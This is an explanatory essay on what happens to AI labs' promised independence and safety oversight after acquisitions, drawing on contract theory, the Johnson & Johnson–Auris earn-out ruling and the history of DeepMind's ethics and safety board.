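# Acquisitions of AI Labs and Whether Promised Independence Survives

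## What changes hands when an AI lab is sold

An AI lab is a company, or a unit inside one, whose main work is developing new artificial intelligence models. Training those models takes more computing power than most young companies can pay for, and large technology companies have absorbed all or part of several well-known labs. Google bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi, and Google hired back the founders of Character.AI, whose chatbots can imitate almost anyone.

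Some labs have a safety mission, a stated aim of limiting the harm their AI could do, even if that means less revenue or slower progress. Founders with this aim who need a bigger company's money cannot be sure that the company shares it, so some ask for promises before they sign. The buyer may promise an ethics board, a ban on certain uses of the technology, or freedom for the lab to choose its own research. When the lab is sold, the power to direct it passes to the buyer, which lawyers call a change of control. The lab's independence afterwards consists mostly of whatever part of that power the buyer has agreed not to use.

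### What an owner can do

A company's owner is ordinarily whoever holds most of the voting shares. The owner can elect the board of directors and generally remove its members, and the board appoints the chief executive. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study from the US Federal Trade Commission, lists approving the budget and deciding on significant corporate changes among a board's usual duties. The owner therefore indirectly decides how much a lab may spend and on what. For an AI lab, this is largely a decision about chips. Even researchers who are free in other respects cannot train a large model without a computing budget.

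An owner can also move people between teams, close projects and decide where the models go. A trained model exists as a set of weights, the billions of numbers that determine its outputs. Anyone with the weights and the machines to run them can use the model, whether or not the people who trained it approve. Where no contract settles a question, the owner normally decides, a power economists call residual control rights.

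Google used powers of this kind in August 2026. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and had run it since 2010, became chairman of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice-president without a chief executive's title and answers to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google. Hassabis wrote that he had decided to hand over his daily duties himself, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026), so this is not a clear case of an owner pushing out a founder, but Google was able to abolish the job of DeepMind chief executive. Google had also recently disbanded the team behind AlphaFold, the protein-structure program for which Hassabis shared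 a Nobel Prize, and some of its members moved to other work, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*.

Customers and lenders have much less influence over a lab than an owner does. A customer can bargain over terms or stop paying. A lender can attach conditions to its money. Microsoft, for example, had given Inflection a line of credit that restricted how Inflection could use the funds, and it removed restrictions as part of the 2024 deal. Such conditions can severely constrain a company short of cash, but they cover only what the loan agreement specifies and end when the borrower repays. A minority investor has more influence than a customer or lender but less than an owner, and how much depends on what else it supplies.

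### Three forms of deal

In a full acquisition, the buyer takes all the shares and so gains control of the model weights and everything else the company owns. The staff usually keep working for the same company, which also keeps its obligations to users. Once the buyer builds the lab's technology into its own products, it owes duties directly to the users of those products. The standard example is Google's acquisition of DeepMind. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its in-house research group, Google Brain, and the combined unit builds Gemini, Google's main family of models.

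In a minority investment, the lab keeps its staff, its model weights and its duty to users. The investor gets a share of the equity and sometimes a vote. DeepMind began this way. Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's investment firm, first bought a 25 percent stake for $1.85 million, according to Observer. Recent investments are much larger. By January 2025, according to public reports collected by FTC staff, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in its rival Anthropic. Google has since announced plans to invest up to $40 billion more in Anthropic. Engadget reports that Google paid $10 billion of this in April 2026 and will pay the rest if Anthropic meets performance milestones.

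Money on that scale buys influence even without votes. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic reportedly carried no voting rights when the FTC staff wrote their report, and Microsoft had held only an observer's seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in 2024. But the staff found other sources of influence in the agreements they read. At least one investor had a right to advance notice of important decisions. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own before launching it on its investor's cloud service. The developers had also committed to spend billions of dollars on computing from their investors.

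Computing supply may be the strongest of these levers. When Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, it found that changes to the terms had made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the CMA said this "may reduce" Microsoft's ability to exert pressure through computing supply, which implies that Microsoft had that ability. The CMA nonetheless closed the inquiry on 5 March 2025 because it saw no basis for a merger review, according to *CMA closes its merger inquiry into the Microsoft/OpenAI partnership* by Latham, one of Microsoft's advisers on the case. An investor can evidently put considerable pressure on a lab without a legal change of control.

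The newest form is the licence-and-hire deal, in which the buyer hires the start-up's key staff and licenses its technology instead of buying the company. Amazon made such a deal with Adept in June 2024, after Microsoft's with Inflection and before Google's with Character.AI. The buyer does not get the start-up's shares, though its money may pay off the old investors. The start-up still owns its models, and the licence limits how the buyer may use the technology. The start-up also remains responsible to users of its existing product, even though it has just lost most or many of the people who built it.

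Microsoft and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) disagreed about whether hiring Inflection's team counted as a change of control. *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (CMA, 2024) records both positions. Microsoft submitted that it had recruited individuals on the open labour market, and that Inflection kept all its products and intellectual property and could do what it liked with them. The CMA replied that British merger law covers business activities, whichever legal entity carries them out. In its view, the team that had moved was the core of the business, because model technology goes out of date quickly unless skilled people keep developing it. The CMA concluded that at least part of Inflection's activities had come under Microsoft's control, but it let the deal stand because it expected no substantial harm to competition.

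That reasoning seems right about where the value lay, and it makes safety promises harder to draft. Suppose a start-up's charter gives an ethics committee extra powers if somebody buys a majority of the shares. A licence-and-hire deal wouldn't trigger those powers, because nobody buys a majority, and the committee would keep only its ordinary powers over a company whose researchers now work elsewhere.

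### Five meanings of independence

People who say that a lab stayed independent after a deal may have any of five different things in mind.

The most common form of independence promised to an acquired lab is freedom to run its daily research, with its own leaders choosing the projects, hiring the staff and deciding what to publish. Buyers have good reason to grant this freedom, since they are paying for a research group that works well and may damage it by interfering. They can also take it back easily, because unless a written promise prevents it, the owner can cut a budget or reassign a team without breaking its word.

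A veto over uses is a right to stop the owner from using the lab's technology for certain purposes, the best-known being military. Granting one means giving up something of commercial value, so the two sides have more to disagree about. Staff without a veto can only object or resign. After Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its technology, multiple employees said publicly that they had resigned over the deal, as Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported. Resignations can embarrass an owner and deprive it of good people, but they do not oblige it to cancel a contract.

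Outside oversight means that people who work for neither the lab nor the buyer can see what the lab is doing and either advise on it or block it. How much this limits the owner depends on whether the overseers can block decisions or only advise, and on who can appoint and dismiss them. An oversight board does not reduce the owner's powers if the owner appoints its members and may ignore their advice.

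Separate legal existence means that the lab is its own company, with its own board. This alone can mean very little, because a parent that holds all the shares also chooses the directors. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company, spun out of DeepMind in 2021 but still belongs to Alphabet. Legal separation gives real protection only when somebody other than the parent has votes or board seats.

The power to leave is the hardest to obtain. Individual researchers can resign, subject to contracts that often restrict where founders may go next. In 2025, FTC staff recalled an earlier agency study of 616 deals by the five largest US technology companies that fell outside the usual merger-notification process. More than 75 percent of those deals included non-compete clauses for founders and key employees. A whole lab can leave only if it can take its people and models and find computing power elsewhere.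 When Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to found a company called Discovery Loop with three colleagues, he said that working outside a public company gave the team room for decisions not purely in the company's financial interest. But Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its cloud computing, Nolan reported.

An invented case shows how a lab can keep one kind of independence and lose the others. A sixty-person lab in Leeds called Tarn sells all its shares to a cloud company. Its founder stays on, picks the projects and publishes what she likes, and for three years nobody from head office interferes. But the parent licenses Tarn's model to a maker of border-surveillance systems over the founder's objections. It lets the appointments of Tarn's two outside ethics advisers lapse, dissolves the company Tarn Ltd and moves the staff onto its own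 payroll. When the founder asks to buy the lab back, the parent refuses and keeps the weights and the chips. A journalist who spent a week at Tarn would find a contented research group and might well report that the lab had kept its independence. Tarn still runs its daily research, but it has no say over how its model is used, no outside oversight, no legal existence and no way to leave the parent.

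### The three main cases

Most of the evidence on what happens to a lab's independence after a deal comes from DeepMind, Inflection and Character.AI, and it is uneven. Neither Google nor DeepMind has published the 2014 contract, so outsiders know its terms only through journalists and the recollections of people who took part. The CMA's decision gives a fuller account of the Inflection deal but redacts the prices. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) reports the price, citing an unnamed source. *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots* (Sisco, 2025) gives the valuation at which the Character.AI deal was to buy out existing investors, which is not the total Google paid.

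| Lab and buyer | Date | Reported price | Form of deal | What was promised or said about independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, Google | January 2014 | Over $500 million (FTC); £400 million, or $650 million (Observer) | Full acquisition | By press and participants' accounts, an ethics and safety board and a ban on military use |
| Inflection, Microsoft | March 2024 | $650 million, largely for the licence (Bloomberg Law) | Licence-and-hire | Microsoft told the CMA that Inflection kept its products and technology and was free to exploit them |
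| Character.AI, Google | August 2024 | Buyout of investors at a $2.5 billion valuation (Sisco) | Licence-and-hire | Google said it had "no ownership stake" and that Character.AI remained "a separate company" |

The DeepMind figures differ because they all go back to press reports of the time. Some of the confusion may come from currency, since £400 million and $650 million were about the same sum at the exchange rate of early 2014. The Inflection deal also came to a reported $650 million, by coincidence.

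The last column mixes two kinds of statement. DeepMind's founders sought commitments that would bind Google after the sale, so one can ask whether Google kept them. Microsoft and Google made no comparable promise of a safety board in the 2024 deals. Their statements concerned nominal independence. They told regulators or the press that the start-up still existed and ran its own affairs, in answer to the suspicion that they had bought a company without calling it a purchase. The Inflection and Character.AI deals can show how much a separate company is worth once its founders and much of its research staff have gone, but not whether a buyer honours a promise about safety.

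## Why a buyer's promise is hard to enforce

The promises that founders get into a contract of sale are covenants, which require the buyer to do or not do certain things after the sale closes. Economists have been explaining since the 1980s why covenants protect sellers imperfectly. They wrote about coal mines and printing presses, but most of their reasoning also applies to AI labs.

### The theory of incomplete contracts

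Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, observed that it can be too costly to write a contract covering every situation. They defined owning an asset as having residual control rights over it, meaning all the rights that the contract does not list. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book and then wants another print run, which the contract does not mention. Whoever owns the printing press decides whether to do it and can charge accordingly.

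*Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the text of Hart's Nobel lecture (2017), illustrates the theory of incomplete contracts with a power station next to a coal mine. The two companies sign a long-term contract for coal but cannot list every possible impurity. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, and the mine can supply cheap, high-ash coal without breaking the contract. The station has no good alternative supplier, so the mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal. If the station had bought the mine at the start, it could order cleaner coal and dismiss a manager who refused.

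But buying the mine also gives its manager less reason to come up with ideas. She used to be able to try them out and keep the profit, whereas now she needs permission from an owner who can refuse it or take much of the gain. The owner would like to promise to interfere only when it would do good. Grossman and Hart argued that he cannot make such a promise binding, because residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody could specify beforehand. A company that promises to leave an AI lab alone has the same difficulty, even if it is sincere.

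Hart and the economist John Moore extended the theory in 1990 to firms with many assets and many workers. They concluded that people who are indispensable to an asset should own it. By that logic, the founders of a young AI lab should keep it, but they often cannot afford the computing power. Hart also described a 1992 model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton that fits this situation. In the model, an entrepreneur gets satisfaction from pursuing a vision for her company, and an investor who takes control may destroy that vision by pursuing only profit. She would pay him not to, but she has no money. A safety mission is a vision of this kind, except that much of the benefit goes to the public.

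### Applying the argument to safety oversight

None of these economists was writing about AI safety. Their argument depends on four premises when it is applied to a buyer who promises to let a board oversee a lab's safety. No contract can list every decision that will matter for safety. The owner makes the decisions that the contract leaves out. The owner will sometimes decide differently from the founders. No outside pressure is strong enough to stop the owner from doing so.

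A contract does not have to list every decision, because it can name the people who decide. One sentence forbidding the lab to release any model without the board's consent would cover risks that nobody had imagined at signing. This is probably the founders' best answer to the problem of unforeseen decisions, and a good reason to ask for a board instead of a list of rules. The parties still have to define a release and agree on who replaces a board member who resigns, and the owner decides whatever they forget to include.

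Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole made a more theoretical objection in 1999, showing that the parties can write a procedure into the contract that makes lying unprofitable. In Hart's example, the mine manager states her costs, and the power station may challenge her by naming a lower figure. If it does, she pays a large fine to a third party and receives an offer for her coal at a price halfway between the two figures. She would lose money by accepting unless her true costs were lower than she had stated, so accepting proves that she lied, and the station collects the fine. If she declines, the station pays a fine for its false challenge. Since she can foresee this, she tells the truth from the start.

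Eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published the procedure, Hart replied that he knew of no contract that used it, and he concluded that people who write contracts are not fully rational. The procedure would suit AI safety particularly badly because it relies on both sides knowing the same facts, and a lab and its owner may honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is.

The premise that owners decide whatever the contract omits holds less well for a research lab than for a coal mine. Hart pointed out that buying a mine would achieve little if only its current manager could run it, because the manager could still demand a large raise for following orders. Researchers who alone know how to train a model have similar power, and DeepMind's threat to leave Google rested on it. Non-compete clauses can weaken that power, and so can standardised work. Hart cited research suggesting that start-ups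 mature partly by standardising what they do until no individual is indispensable.

Unsafe products lead to lawsuits and drive customers away, so an owner shares some of the founders' interest in safety. Hart accepted that competition can protect quality where customers notice a decline and can go elsewhere, but he was much less hopeful about prisons. American governments' contracts with private prison companies cover food, hygiene and health care in some detail, but contain few binding terms on the use of force or the quality of the guards. A company can save money by hiring unqualified guards, and Hart and two colleagues found some evidence of more violence in private prisons. A lab's owner could likewise hold every safety meeting the contract requires and save money on the people who attend. Customers may never notice, especially if the people at risk are not customers.

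Reputation is the main thing besides the contract that might restrain the owner, because a company that hopes to buy more labs has a reason to treat the last one well. Grossman and Hart left repeated dealings out of their model but acknowledged that reputation can help enforce unwritten agreements. This works only if the founders of the next lab can find out whether the buyer kept its word, which will be hard if the contract is secret, as DeepMind's still is.

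### Obstacles in court

Even a clear promise needs somebody to enforce it. The dispute over Johnson & Johnson's 2019 purchase of Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, is a recent guide to how American judges treat buyers' promises. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, ruled in 2024, and the state's Supreme Court reviewed the ruling in January 2026. Courts elsewhere, including in England, might approach some of these questions differently.

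A buyer's lawyers will first look for vague wording in the promise. Johnson & Johnson had promised Auris vast resources and a "light touch" after the sale. In *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson* (Will, 2024), the trial judge dismissed most of these assurances as too aspirational to support a claim of fraud. A court would probably dismiss a buyer's assurance that it will respect a lab's culture of safety for the same reason.

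Judges are reluctant to fix a badly drafted promise. Every Delaware contract includes an unwritten duty, the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which courts can use to fill gaps. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026), the Delaware Supreme Court treated it as a last resort and reviewed several cases in which it had failed. In one, a seller assumed that the buyer would spend at least $1 million on marketing, but the contract set no minimum. The court refused to add one because the seller could easily have asked for it. Founders who assume that a buyer will fund their safety team, without getting a figure in writing, face much the same risk.

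In another of LeGrow's precedents, a partner had agreed not to compete in "Cellular Service", which the contract defined by the government licences of the time. Regulators later created licences for a new kind of wireless service, and the court refused to extend the ban to it. A safety covenant that names today's type of AI model could go out of date in the same way.

The requirement of good faith gives more protection when a contract leaves one side some discretion. LeGrow cited a 2017 decision that let investors pursue a claim against a managing partner who had used a committee with conflicts of interest to create a false appearance of independence. A buyer might face a similar claim if it promised an independent safety board and then filled it with people who depended on the buyer.

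Somebody must also have standing, the legal right to bring a claim. In general, only the parties to a contract, and any outsiders they meant to give that right, can sue over it. Members of the public would rarely qualify. The lab may be a party, but the buyer now owns it and chooses the directors who would have to approve the lawsuit. That leaves the sellers, who already have their money. Many now work for the company they would be suing and may hold shares that they would lose if they left, so even a founder with a good claim might never bring it.

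If the founder sues and wins, the usual remedy is money, enough to put her where she would have been if the buyer had kept its promise. But suppose the buyer dissolves a safety board and the lab then releases a model that helps criminals defraud pensioners. The founder herself has lost no money, so a court might award her almost nothing. She would rather the court order the buyer to restore the board. Courts can order a party to perform a contract, but they hesitate when performance is no longer practical. LeGrow doubted that a court could still make J&J renegotiate a clause years after the sale. The parties can agree in advance on a sum owed for a breach, though courts in many countries will not enforce one that they regard as a punishment.

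The buyer can also try to change the promise. The parties to a contract can amend it whenever they agree, and after a sale the buyer controls the other party's pay, budget and prospects. The buyer might offer the founders more computing power in exchange for a weaker board. They could reasonably accept, particularly if they expect to lose a confrontation. The public, which the board was supposed to protect, has no say in the amendment.

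A final obstacle is that the parent's directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, so they may feel unable to give up a profitable contract for a promise that nobody can enforce. J&J's lawyers made a related argument for preserving a buyer's commercial judgment, telling the Supreme Court that a merger agreement "is not a suicide pact", but the judges held J&J to its agreement. Directors also have wide freedom to decide what is good for a company, and they can usually justify honouring a safety promise as a way to keep staff or avoid scandal. Their duties are therefore more an excuse to break a weak promise than a legal obligation to do so. Some labs have tried to change these duties by using trusts or becoming public benefit corporations.

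### When it pays to keep a promise

Even a promise that no court would enforce may hold if breaking it costs the buyer enough in other ways. Let *p* be the chance that somebody sues and wins, *D* the damages, *S* the cost of losing staff, *R* the cost to the buyer's reputation and *G* the gain from breaking the promise. A buyer that cares only about money keeps its word if

*pD* + *S* + *R* > *G*.

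Suppose Tarn, the invented lab in Leeds, had obtained a written promise that its parent would never license its model for surveillance. In the first year the model is worth £120 million to the parent, and surveillance contracts would bring in another £40 million. If the parent broke its word, the founder would have a 20 percent chance of winning a lawsuit but could prove losses of only £5 million, so expected damages are £1 million. She and her closest colleagues would also leave, and the model would lose half its value, or £60 million, because nobody else knows how to improve it. Other founders would hear what happened and demand more money to sell to the same parent, which would cost it another £30 million. Breaking the promise would cost the parent £91 million and bring in £40 million, so it keeps the promise.

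Five years later the model is worth £600 million, and surveillance contracts would bring in £200 million. The parent's other engineers have learned to train the model, so the founding team's departure would destroy only a tenth of its value, which is again £60 million. The total cost of breaking the promise is still £91 million, but the gain is now more than twice that, so the parent signs the surveillance contracts.

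The table separates the two changes, with all amounts in millions of pounds.

| Situation | Expected damages | Staff leaving | Reputation | Total cost | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 | 60 | 30 | 91 | 40 | Promise holds |
| Model worth more, know-how still with founders | 1 | 300 | 30 | 331 | 200 | Promise holds |
| Model worth the same, know-how has spread | 1 | 12 | 30 | 43 | 40 | Promise barely holds |
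| Model worth more, know-how has spread | 1 | 60 | 30 | 91 | 200 | Promise fails |

The promise can survive a rise in the model's value while the founders are indispensable, because their threat to leave grows with that value. But once the share of the model's value that would leave with them (here a tenth) is smaller than the gain from surveillance as a share of that value (here a third), every increase in value makes breaking the promise more attractive. With these figures, the parent breaks it once the model is worth about £133 million. Founders may therefore see a promise work well for years and wrongly conclude that the contract protects them.

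The figures are made up, and the less certain ones could be too high or too low. Keeping the contract secret would reduce the damage to the parent's reputation. Employees who feel betrayed may stay and do worse work, which would add to the staff cost. Hart and Moore called this "shading", and Hart reported laboratory experiments in which people shaded even though it cost them money.

A larger money remedy could deter the parent from breaking its promise in the fifth year. Suppose the contract required the parent to pay the sellers £200 million if it licensed the model for surveillance, and the sellers had a 75 percent chance of collecting. Expected damages would rise from £1 million to £150 million, and the total cost of breaking the promise would rise to £240 million, more than the £200 million gain. Auris's shareholders obtained an even larger remedy.

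### The promise that Johnson & Johnson broke

Auris's leaders were reluctant to sell, for reasons many AI founders would recognise. They feared losing the autonomy that had let them work quickly, and J&J already had a rival surgical robot called Verb. J&J persuaded them with $3.4 billion up front and an earn-out of up to $2.35 billion, a further payment owed only if the business reached agreed targets after the sale. Eight of the ten targets depended on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearing Auris's two robots, iPlatform and Monarch, for particular uses by particular dates. The other two depended on sales.

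Auris knew that a buyer in control of the robots could also make them miss the targets, so it negotiated a covenant against this. J&J had to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the regulatory targets, defined as its usual efforts for its own "priority" medical devices. Judges could therefore compare J&J's efforts on the Auris robots with its efforts on those devices. Both sides understood that only one J&J product, an orthopaedic robot called Velys, qualified as a priority device. A separate clause forbade J&J to act with the intent to avoid the earn-out or to let the cost of the earn-out influence business decisions.

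Will found that J&J broke the promise "almost immediately". Within days of closing, it started Project Manhattan, a contest between iPlatform and Verb. Auris moved more than 80 people off their planned work to prepare its months-old prototype to compete with a more mature machine. iPlatform won, and J&J then combined it with Verb and transferred over 200 Verb employees to the project. Within a year, every engineer on iPlatform's original clinical engineering team had left. J&J's executives knew that combining the robots would cause delays. When the chief executive asked why the combined robot had a lower valuation than the two separate ones, the finance chief replied that the figures improved after considering the effect on the earn-out. J&J shelved iPlatform by the end of 2021 and never paid any of the $2.35 billion.

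J&J said in its defence that it had spent $2.25 billion on the programme. The judges replied that much of this had gone to Verb and other projects, and that a large budget does not prove a company made the efforts it promised. Likewise, a lab's owner could not answer a complaint about safety oversight merely by citing how much it had spent on the lab.

Will calculated damages by multiplying the contract value of each iPlatform target by the chance of success that the parties had estimated at the time of the sale. The first target was worth $400 million and had a 75 percent chance, so it added $300 million. Five others, including one that either robot could have met, were worth $150 million each and had an 80 percent chance, so together they added $600 million. Will added about $61 million for fraud because J&J's chief executive had described a Monarch target as nearly certain without mentioning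 that a patient had died in a study of a catheter on which the target depended, or that the FDA was investigating. With interest, the award came to more than $1 billion.

The Supreme Court removed the $300 million for the first target. The contract had required clearance through "510(k)", the FDA's route for devices similar to ones already on sale. After the purchase closed, the FDA ruled out 510(k) for a first-generation robot like iPlatform and directed it to a route for novel devices. Will had used the implied covenant to treat the two routes as equivalent. LeGrow disagreed, because the FDA had raised doubts before the parties signed and they could have written in an alternative route. *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (Holmes, Halper and Crough, 2026) sees the ruling as an illustration of the implied covenant's limits. The ruling also supports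 Grossman and Hart's theory, because circumstances changed in a way the contract did not provide for and the owner benefited.

The rest of the award survived. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the sellers, put the final judgment of 26 January 2026 at about $811 million and called it the largest earn-out award in Delaware's history. Other buyers have lost similar cases. Fried Frank's *M&A/PE Quarterly, September 2024* (2024) reported that, the day after Will's ruling, the Court of Chancery also found against the buyer in an earn-out dispute over Alexion.

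Three features made the promise to Auris easier to enforce than a typical promise of safety oversight. Its targets had definitions, dates and prices, so the judges did not have to decide what makes a good relationship between parent and subsidiary. The sellers wanted money, which a court can award long after the project has failed. And the contract named a company, Fortis Advisors, to represent the former shareholders, and it could sue J&J even though Auris's founder had taken a senior job there. Even so, Fortis sued in October 2020 and waited more than five years for the final judgment. It lost its contract claims over Monarch's targets because the judges thought J&J's efforts on that robot were flawed but reasonable.

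Founders of an AI lab could copy parts of this arrangement. The buyer could owe part of the price only if, in any of the first five years, the safety board did not meet or lacked its named outside members or access to new models. If the payment instead depended on the board meeting, the buyer would save money by dissolving it. A representative of the former shareholders could sue for the payment without risking anyone's job. But the shareholders would profit from the breach and might prefer it to a working board, or they might waive the requirement for a smaller sum. The representative would need instructions to put the board first, and probably a duty to somebody other than the shareholders. Even then, a court might well award money after the harm was done. Will awarded Auris's shareholders more than $1 billion and still described the potential of their robots as "irretrievably lost".

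## The ethics and safety board promised to DeepMind

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google, they asked for an ethics and safety board. They wanted protection that could take effect before any damage was done, whereas Auris's shareholders won their money years after the damage to the robots.

The strength of an oversight board depends on who appoints its members, what they can see, whether they can veto a decision, and whether they report in public. An owner who appoints the members can replace a troublesome one with someone more agreeable when their term ends. Members who see little of the lab's work may not learn about a dangerous project until the press reports it. A board with a veto can block the owner's decision, while a board that can only report in public can make a bad decision more damaging to the owner's reputation.

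These properties also depend on one another. A board with a veto but poor access can block only the projects that somebody tells it about. If a board sees everything but can neither block nor publish, it has to rely on persuasion.

### The bargain of 2014

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. According to an interview in Executive Functions' *The many challenges of AI safety*, Hassabis and Legg had bonded over a lecture in which Legg projected that by about 2030 AI systems could be cleverer than humans, have their own goals and perhaps start to threaten people. The interview describes two conditions of the sale to Google: Google would not use DeepMind's AI for military purposes, and an ethics committee separate from Google's corporate leadership would oversee it.

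The founders could ask for this because Facebook also wanted to buy DeepMind. In The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the lab, said that to the best of his knowledge Google's offer was not the highest. He said the founders chose Google partly because it promised a neutral board. Tallinn had not taken part in the negotiations, and he did not name the higher bidder.

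If he was right, the sellers accepted a lower price in exchange for the board. They had the most bargaining power just before they signed, because afterwards they could no longer threaten to sell to Facebook if Google didn't set up the board. Google conceded little that mattered to it in 2014, because nobody was close to building the kind of AI that most worried the founders.

Google did not mention the board when it announced the acquisition. The public learned of the board only through a leak to The Information, a technology news site, and senior people at DeepMind later confirmed it. Google had therefore made no detailed public commitment that outsiders could check its later actions against.

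### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

In 2019, The Economist's magazine *1843* published the most detailed account of the legal terms. According to 9to5Google's summary, *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*, Google and DeepMind signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition. The agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. It also gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind created, meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks.

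On this account, the founders dealt with the problem of incomplete contracts by settling who would decide questions the contract left open. The magazine's source said the arrangement had solid legal backing and was more than a cosmetic concession.

But the account of the contract comes from one unnamed person familiar with the deal, and neither company has published the text. Outsiders do not know how the contract defines AGI, who decides whether DeepMind has built it, whether the parties can cancel the agreement, or who could sue over it. 9to5Google presumed that the contract also bound Alphabet, which became Google's parent company in 2015. It is also unclear whether the agreement survived DeepMind's merger with Google Brain in 2023.

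Whether the board ever has any power could depend on how AGI is defined. Suppose Google wants to sell a DeepMind model that can do nine out of ten office jobs. Google could argue that the model is not AGI because it fails at the tenth, and the board could do little unless the contract says who decides. Google was free to use DeepMind research that fell short of AGI in its business. By 2019 the lab was helping to manage energy use in Google's data centres and had supplied the software that adjusts screen brightness on Android phones.

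The board's members are also unknown, though 9to5Google repeated a rumour that they included all three founders. Futurism, which covered the same article, inferred that AGI might stay under the control of Hassabis and his team. A board of founders could protect DeepMind's mission from Google, but nobody would oversee the founders. The board would also weaken as they left. Suleyman left Google in 2022 and later joined Microsoft, one of Google's main competitors in AI.

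### From SpaceX to an internal board

The safety board that met in August 2015 included outsiders. It met at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman were among the guests. Hassabis hoped at the time that the world's best AI researchers would avoid a race by working together on a single team. That December, Musk and several others launched OpenAI as a competitor to Google, and Hoffman was one of its early backers.

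Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* describes Hassabis's anger. In a passage quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Hassabis had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and that they exploited what they learned there to "double-cross him". This is Hassabis's side of the story. The review also mentions Musk's strong reaction to Google co-founder Larry Page, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity, so Musk may have wanted a rival to Google partly for safety reasons.

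Whatever Musk's motives, DeepMind had given its board members access without dealing with conflicts of interest. People who understand AI well enough to judge a lab's plans could often build or finance a competitor. A lab can ask them to sign confidentiality agreements and can exclude anyone who invests in the field, but it will then have fewer experts to choose from.

Five months after the SpaceX meeting, a Guardian reporter asked Hassabis whether DeepMind would publish anything about its ethics board. He replied that DeepMind had convened the board and it was progressing very well. He called it "an internal board" whose main purpose for now was to educate its members, and said it had done nothing major enough to announce. He did not say whether this was a new board or what remained of the one that had met at SpaceX.

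By January 2017, the Guardian had asked Google and DeepMind several times who sat on the ethics and safety board and what it discussed. DeepMind would not say, or confirm that the board had ever officially met. A spokesperson said that DeepMind needed independent experts from outside AI and that it took time to teach them about the field. The newspaper pointed out that Lucid.AI, a Texan start-up, had a six-person ethics board whose membership was public.

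Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had made the dangers of advanced AI widely known, defended the delay. He said the board dealt with long-term issues, so setting it up well probably mattered more than setting it up quickly. He also said he could not think of another small group that had joined a large company and set up a way to police the company's use of the group's inventions. That is a fair reason for the board to start slowly, but it doesn't explain why its membership was secret, since publishing the names would have taken little time.

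In May 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported on a video call between Hassabis and his staff. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), Hassabis said that an ethics board "staffed mostly by senior Google executives" would review DeepMind's research and its applications. He also told staff that DeepMind's long negotiation for a more autonomous legal structure had ended.

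According to The Verge, Parmy Olson, who wrote the Journal's report, identified the reviewing body as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. Fudzilla (2021) reported that Suleyman, by then at Google, already sat on it and that Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, was about to join. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the lab still had "operational autonomy". That may have been true of its daily research, but Tallinn had understood Google to be promising a neutral board, and seven years later the reviewers were mostly Google's own executives. In the Journal's report, Olson did not mention what had happened to the earlier board.

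### Outside reviewers at DeepMind Health

DeepMind handled oversight of its medical work much more openly. When it launched its DeepMind Health unit in February 2016, it announced a panel of outside reviewers. The unit built Streams, an app for Britain's National Health Service (NHS) that alerts nurses and doctors when blood tests suggest acute kidney injury, sudden damage that shows few early signs and can kill. DeepMind announced the panel because the app needed patients' records and many people distrusted any company with ties to Google.

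The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel's *Annual Report* (2017) lists nine members, including Lancet editor Richard Horton, venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge and former member of parliament Julian Huppert. According to DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017), they could ask any question, explore any area and reach their own conclusions. Suleyman wrote in a foreword that he wanted people with reputations for integrity who "could be angry and critical" (quoted in Suleyman and King, *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, 2017).

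Panel members signed no non-disclosure agreements and at first received no pay. They could hire outside experts at the company's expense but could not veto anything. Their only obligation was to publish a report each year. In comments that the Science Media Centre collected, Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society urged other companies with sensitive data to copy the arrangement.

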